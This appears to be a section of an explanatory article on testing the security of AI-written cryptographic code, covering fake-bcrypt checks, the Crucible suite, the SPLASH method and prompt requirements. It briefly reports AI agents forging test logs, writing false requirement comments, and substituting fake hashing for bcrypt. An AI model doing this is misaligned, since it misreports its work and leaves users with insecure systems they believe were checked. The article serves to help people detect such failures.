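Property tests have found serious errors in code written by specialists. In 2018, Mouha and colleagues tested the reference programs from the contest that produced the hash standard SHA-3. Without relying on the source code, they found bugs in many of the programs, including two of the five finalists (described in Fenzi, Gilcher and Virdia, 2026). *Finding Bugs and Features Using Cryptographically-Informed Functional Testing*, the 2026 paper, also compared property tests with ordinary fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of unusual inputs and mostly looks for crashes. Fuzzing seemed less effective at finding logic errors.

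Property tests check only the properties someone thought to test, so a function can pass them all and still have a weakness that none of them cover.

### The results for the fake bcrypt

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the call to a library | Fails | The code imports no bcrypt library |
| Compare with a published answer | Fails | SHA-256 gives a different result |
| Exchange hashes with a real library | Fails in both directions | Neither program can reproduce the other's result |
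| Measure the time at each cost | Fails | The time stays the same |
| Change only the cost | Fails | The final 31 characters stay the same |
| Hash one password twice | Passes | Each hash has a new random salt |

A team that can run only one of these tests should check whether the generated code and a real bcrypt library accept each other's hashes. The test takes a few lines of code and requires no knowledge of Blowfish. It also exposes the 12-pass version and, with an Argon2 library instead, the fake Argon2.

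### Conformance suites

Some standards have too many rules for a few test vectors to cover. A conformance suite is a large set of tests that checks an implementation against a standard rule by rule. Symbolic Software, a company that audits cryptographic code, offers a free one called *Crucible*. It covers ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme, which are both recent US standards meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

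The company based Crucible's 129 tests on kinds of mistakes it had found in real software. For example, ML-KEM converts numbers into another form to multiply them quickly, and some programs left out the step that converts them back. Others contained a safety check that never took effect. The suite also alters encrypted messages and checks whether ML-KEM responds as the standard requires.

To use Crucible, a programmer writes a small adapter that passes Crucible's requests to the software being tested and returns the answers. If the adapter also accepts a fixed starting value in place of random numbers, Crucible can compare the software's output byte for byte with that of its own reference version. Otherwise, it can run only the less exact tests.

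Symbolic Software ran the suite on 15 implementations in five programming languages, counting its own reference version. They included the ones that Amazon, Cloudflare and the Go programming language use. It found two departures from the standard and no security vulnerabilities:

- Three related libraries accepted invalid public keys. ML-KEM's keys consist of numbers from 0 to 3,328, stored in 12 bits, which have room for values up to 4,095. The standard requires software to reject anything above 3,328, but these libraries accepted 3,329. Two programs could then derive different secrets from the same key.
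- Bouncy Castle, a Java library, accepted a private key of 2,399 bytes where the standard requires 2,400. A damaged key file could therefore produce wrong results without an error.

Ordinary test vectors would probably miss both faults because they usually contain valid keys. To find a missing check, a test suite has to include invalid input deliberately.

The good results support the advice to use a maintained library, but they are incomplete because most of the implementations don't give outsiders access to their internal steps, so Crucible had to skip many tests. Amazon's library passed 33 tests, and Crucible skipped 45. The severity labels also need some care, since Crucible's sample output marks the acceptance of 3,329 as "critical", while the company calls it a conformance gap with limited practical impact in its own write-up. Symbolic Software didn't set out to test AI-written cryptography,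 and these results don't measure it.

### Ask a model to look for the flaw

Most application code, such as one company's permission checks, has no published correct outputs or conformance suite to test against. A tester who doesn't know what is missing may therefore ask another AI model for help.

Hansen tried this too. Before asking Claude for a program, he had written and released his own in Rust, a language he was still learning. After rejecting Claude's version, he asked Claude to criticise the security of his. It found several real bugs. In one, the program was supposed to erase sensitive data when it finished, but didn't if it crashed. He redesigned the program as a result. Hansen still opposes letting models write any of GnuPG's code, but he thinks they can be useful critics.

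*Beyond Static Tools* (Masood and Vargas Martin, 2024) compared language models with scanners on known examples of cryptographic misuse in Java. In one collection with 144 real misuses, ChatGPT missed 3 and the scanner CryptoGuard missed 24. In another, ChatGPT found all 477 but also raised many false alarms. CryptoGuard's rules could be very literal. For example, it recognised the outdated cipher DES when a programmer wrote "DES" but not "des", which Java treats as the same.

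#### How SPLASH compares two reviews

Rahman and colleagues built SPLASH to get more precise information from a model than a written opinion provides. SPLASH removes the comments from a finished program and gives the program to a model, called the auditor, with two different instructions. One is to review the code for vulnerabilities as an attacker would, and the other is to review its readability and style. In both cases, the auditor is instructed to repeat the code unchanged if nothing needs fixing.

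The auditor doesn't actually write a review. SPLASH feeds it the original program one token at a time and records how likely the auditor was to write that token next. If the security review makes a token much less likely than the style review does, the auditor would probably have changed the code there for security reasons. Rahman and colleagues call the difference audit pressure. For a token t:

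```
d(t)  =  ln P(t | style review)  −  ln P(t | security review)
```

P is the probability of the token given the instruction and all the code before it, and ln is the natural logarithm. SPLASH counts negative differences as zero, then adds the values for all the tokens in a statement to get that statement's score. A program's score is its highest statement score.

Take the DeepSeek program, described earlier, that passes a user's text to `eval`. Two tokens on that line stood out. The style review gave them probabilities of 2% and 51%, and the security review gave both less than 1%. Using 1% for the security review gives the smallest values they could have:

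```
First token:    ln(0.02 / 0.01)  =  0.7
Second token:   ln(0.51 / 0.01)  =  3.9
Both together:                      4.6
```

A token that is equally likely under both reviews adds nothing to the score, even if the token is rare. Under the assumptions of Rahman and colleagues' model, if no security fix has begun before a statement with a score of 4.6, there is a 99% chance (1 − e^(−4.6)) that one would begin there.

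SPLASH can detect a missing check even though the code contains no tokens for it. The auditor predicts that the check will start at a certain point, so it gives a low probability to the other code there. The pressure therefore appears on the line just after the gap.

#### How well it works

The main experiment used groups of up to six programs that one model had written for the same task. The results include only groups with at least one secure and one insecure program that worked. SPLASH chose a secure program in 74% of these groups, compared with 54% for a random choice. Across 4,091 insecure programs, it ranked the flawed statement first in 58% and among the top three in 85%. A random order would put it first in 9%.

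Rahman and colleagues also compared SPLASH with GPT-5.6 Sol, which they asked to name the vulnerable lines, on a smaller sample:

| Result on the same sample | SPLASH | GPT-5.6 Sol | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a secure program | 77% | 68% | 53% |
| Ranked the flawed statement first | 54% | 70% | 8% |
| Ranked it among the top three | 80% | 95% | 25% |
| Flagged an insecure program, with 12% false alarms | 32% | 21% | 12% |

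GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly better than SPLASH at finding the flawed line. SPLASH's lead in choosing programs could be due to chance, because the sample had only 120 decisive groups. At the false-alarm rate in the last row, SPLASH still missed about two-thirds of the insecure programs.

A much simpler method also did well. When the researchers just asked SPLASH's auditor whether each program contained a vulnerability, its answers led to a secure choice in 74% of the main experiment's decisive groups. Comparing two reviews therefore adds little when choosing a program. Its main advantage is that it points to a specific line, but this is harder in long programs. In those with 36 or more statements, SPLASH ranked the flawed statement first in 29% of cases.

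SPLASH only compares programs, so if all six are insecure, as is common, it will still choose one. Scores from different tasks aren't comparable either. For flaws in signature checks, a secure program from one task usually scored as more suspicious than an insecure program from another. Nobody has reported testing SPLASH on a function with a false name.

### State the requirement before the code exists

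A security feature is easier to check if the request specified exactly what the feature had to do. Clear requirements also make the code more secure, though the evidence is mixed on whether they produce more usable programs.

Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, gave coding models a list of security requirements selected for each task. The list included no code or information about the tests. On 59 Python tasks, the share of Claude Code's programs that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. On 28 larger tasks, in which a model wrote the server side of an application, the share of working programs that resisted every test attack rose from 65% to 86%.

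However, fewer of the larger programs worked with the list. Without it, 26 of the 28 worked and 17 were also secure. With it, 21 worked and 18 were also secure, so the number that both worked and were secure hardly changed. The tests caused some of the failures. For example, one program required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test tried to register with `pass1`. Other failures were errors in the code, such as a program that depended on a hash library that wasn't installed.

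Farinha also wrote the manual that the requirements came from, and no outside experts have reviewed its content. The tests came from other researchers.

Asking for security in general terms achieves less. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) gave Claude Code 48 tasks, five times each. When they asked for code that was secure as well as functional, the share of outputs that passed the security tests rose from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share that worked fell from 94.2% to 88.8%. The share that both worked and passed the security tests rose only from 86.7% to 87.9%.

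#### New labels that also need checking

The models in Farinha's study often wrote the number of a requirement in a comment next to the code that was supposed to meet it. These comments make a reviewer's work easier, but they can be false. Farinha checked 202 of them by searching each file for the control named in the comment, and found it in 192 cases. The other ten comments may have been false, although a text search can miss a control that is there. Finding a control also doesn't show that it works.

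These comments may have misled the AI judge that marked the Python tasks. In two of its 371 decisions on the programs written with requirements, the judge cited a requirement number in a comment as its reason for a pass. It also passed two programs on every security test although they hadn't run properly. Code for another task, which asked for a password hash with a fixed salt, passed all the security tests too. Hashing the same password twice would have revealed the weakness.

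Tests written by a model can also be wrong. Al Mamun and Uddin built a system in which one agent writes tests before another writes the code, so that the tests can't copy the code's mistakes. This usually helped, but one test wrongly expected a folder's own name to appear in the list of its contents. The original program was correct, and the system broke it by adding a made-up entry to the list.

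A published standard avoids this problem because its correct answers don't depend on the agent. A user who wants password storage could therefore write: "Use the bcrypt package at cost 12. The package must accept every hash you store. If you can't install it, stop and tell me." Each instruction is easy to check, and the last gives the agent an acceptable way to fail, which greatly reduced substitution in Matter's experiments.

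### Checks for people who can't read code

An agent can run the tests in this section for its user, but the user then depends on the agent's report, and agents have sometimes forged test logs. A check is safer when a person runs it and it produces visible evidence outside the agent's control.

The owner of a website can test password storage without reading the program:

1. Create a test account with a made-up password that nobody uses elsewhere.
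2. Open the database, which many hosting services display as a table, and copy the stored hash for that account.
3. Enter the password and the hash into a bcrypt checking tool that the agent didn't write.
4. Delete the account.

If the tool reports that the password and hash don't match, the hash isn't ordinary bcrypt, even if it starts with the same characters as a bcrypt hash. The cause may still be innocent, since some sites deliberately run passwords through another function first, but the owner can now ask why the two don't match.

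The owner can check for missing encryption by saving an unusual phrase in the application and looking for it in the database. If the phrase appears there in plain text, the application hasn't encrypted it. If the stored text looks scrambled, the owner should also try decoding it as Base64, which would have exposed the `securelyStoreTokens` function. To test permissions, the owner can sign in with an ordinary account and try to open an administrator's page.

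Anyone can also ask a second AI model to check the code. Hansen's experience is encouraging, but he is a programmer and could judge whether the bugs were real. People without that knowledge will do better with narrow questions than with a general request for a security review. For example, "Which line runs bcrypt, and which package does it come from?" has a short answer that another person can confirm in a minute.

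Most working programmers can trace a call and run known-answer, exchange, timing and property tests. SPLASH needs a powerful graphics card and someone to set it up, and is most useful to a team that already generates several versions of each program. Crucible needs a programmer to write the adapter and a specialist to interpret the failures. Very few projects have the resources for a mathematical proof.

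People who use someone else's website have the fewest options, because they can't see the stored hash. On some sites, they can test for bcrypt, which ignores everything after the first 72 bytes of a password. A user can set a password of 80 ordinary letters, sign out, and try to sign in with only the first 72. If that works, the site probably uses bcrypt, though the test doesn't reveal the work factor. If it doesn't, the test is inconclusive, because some sites that use real bcrypt refuse long passwords or hash them first.
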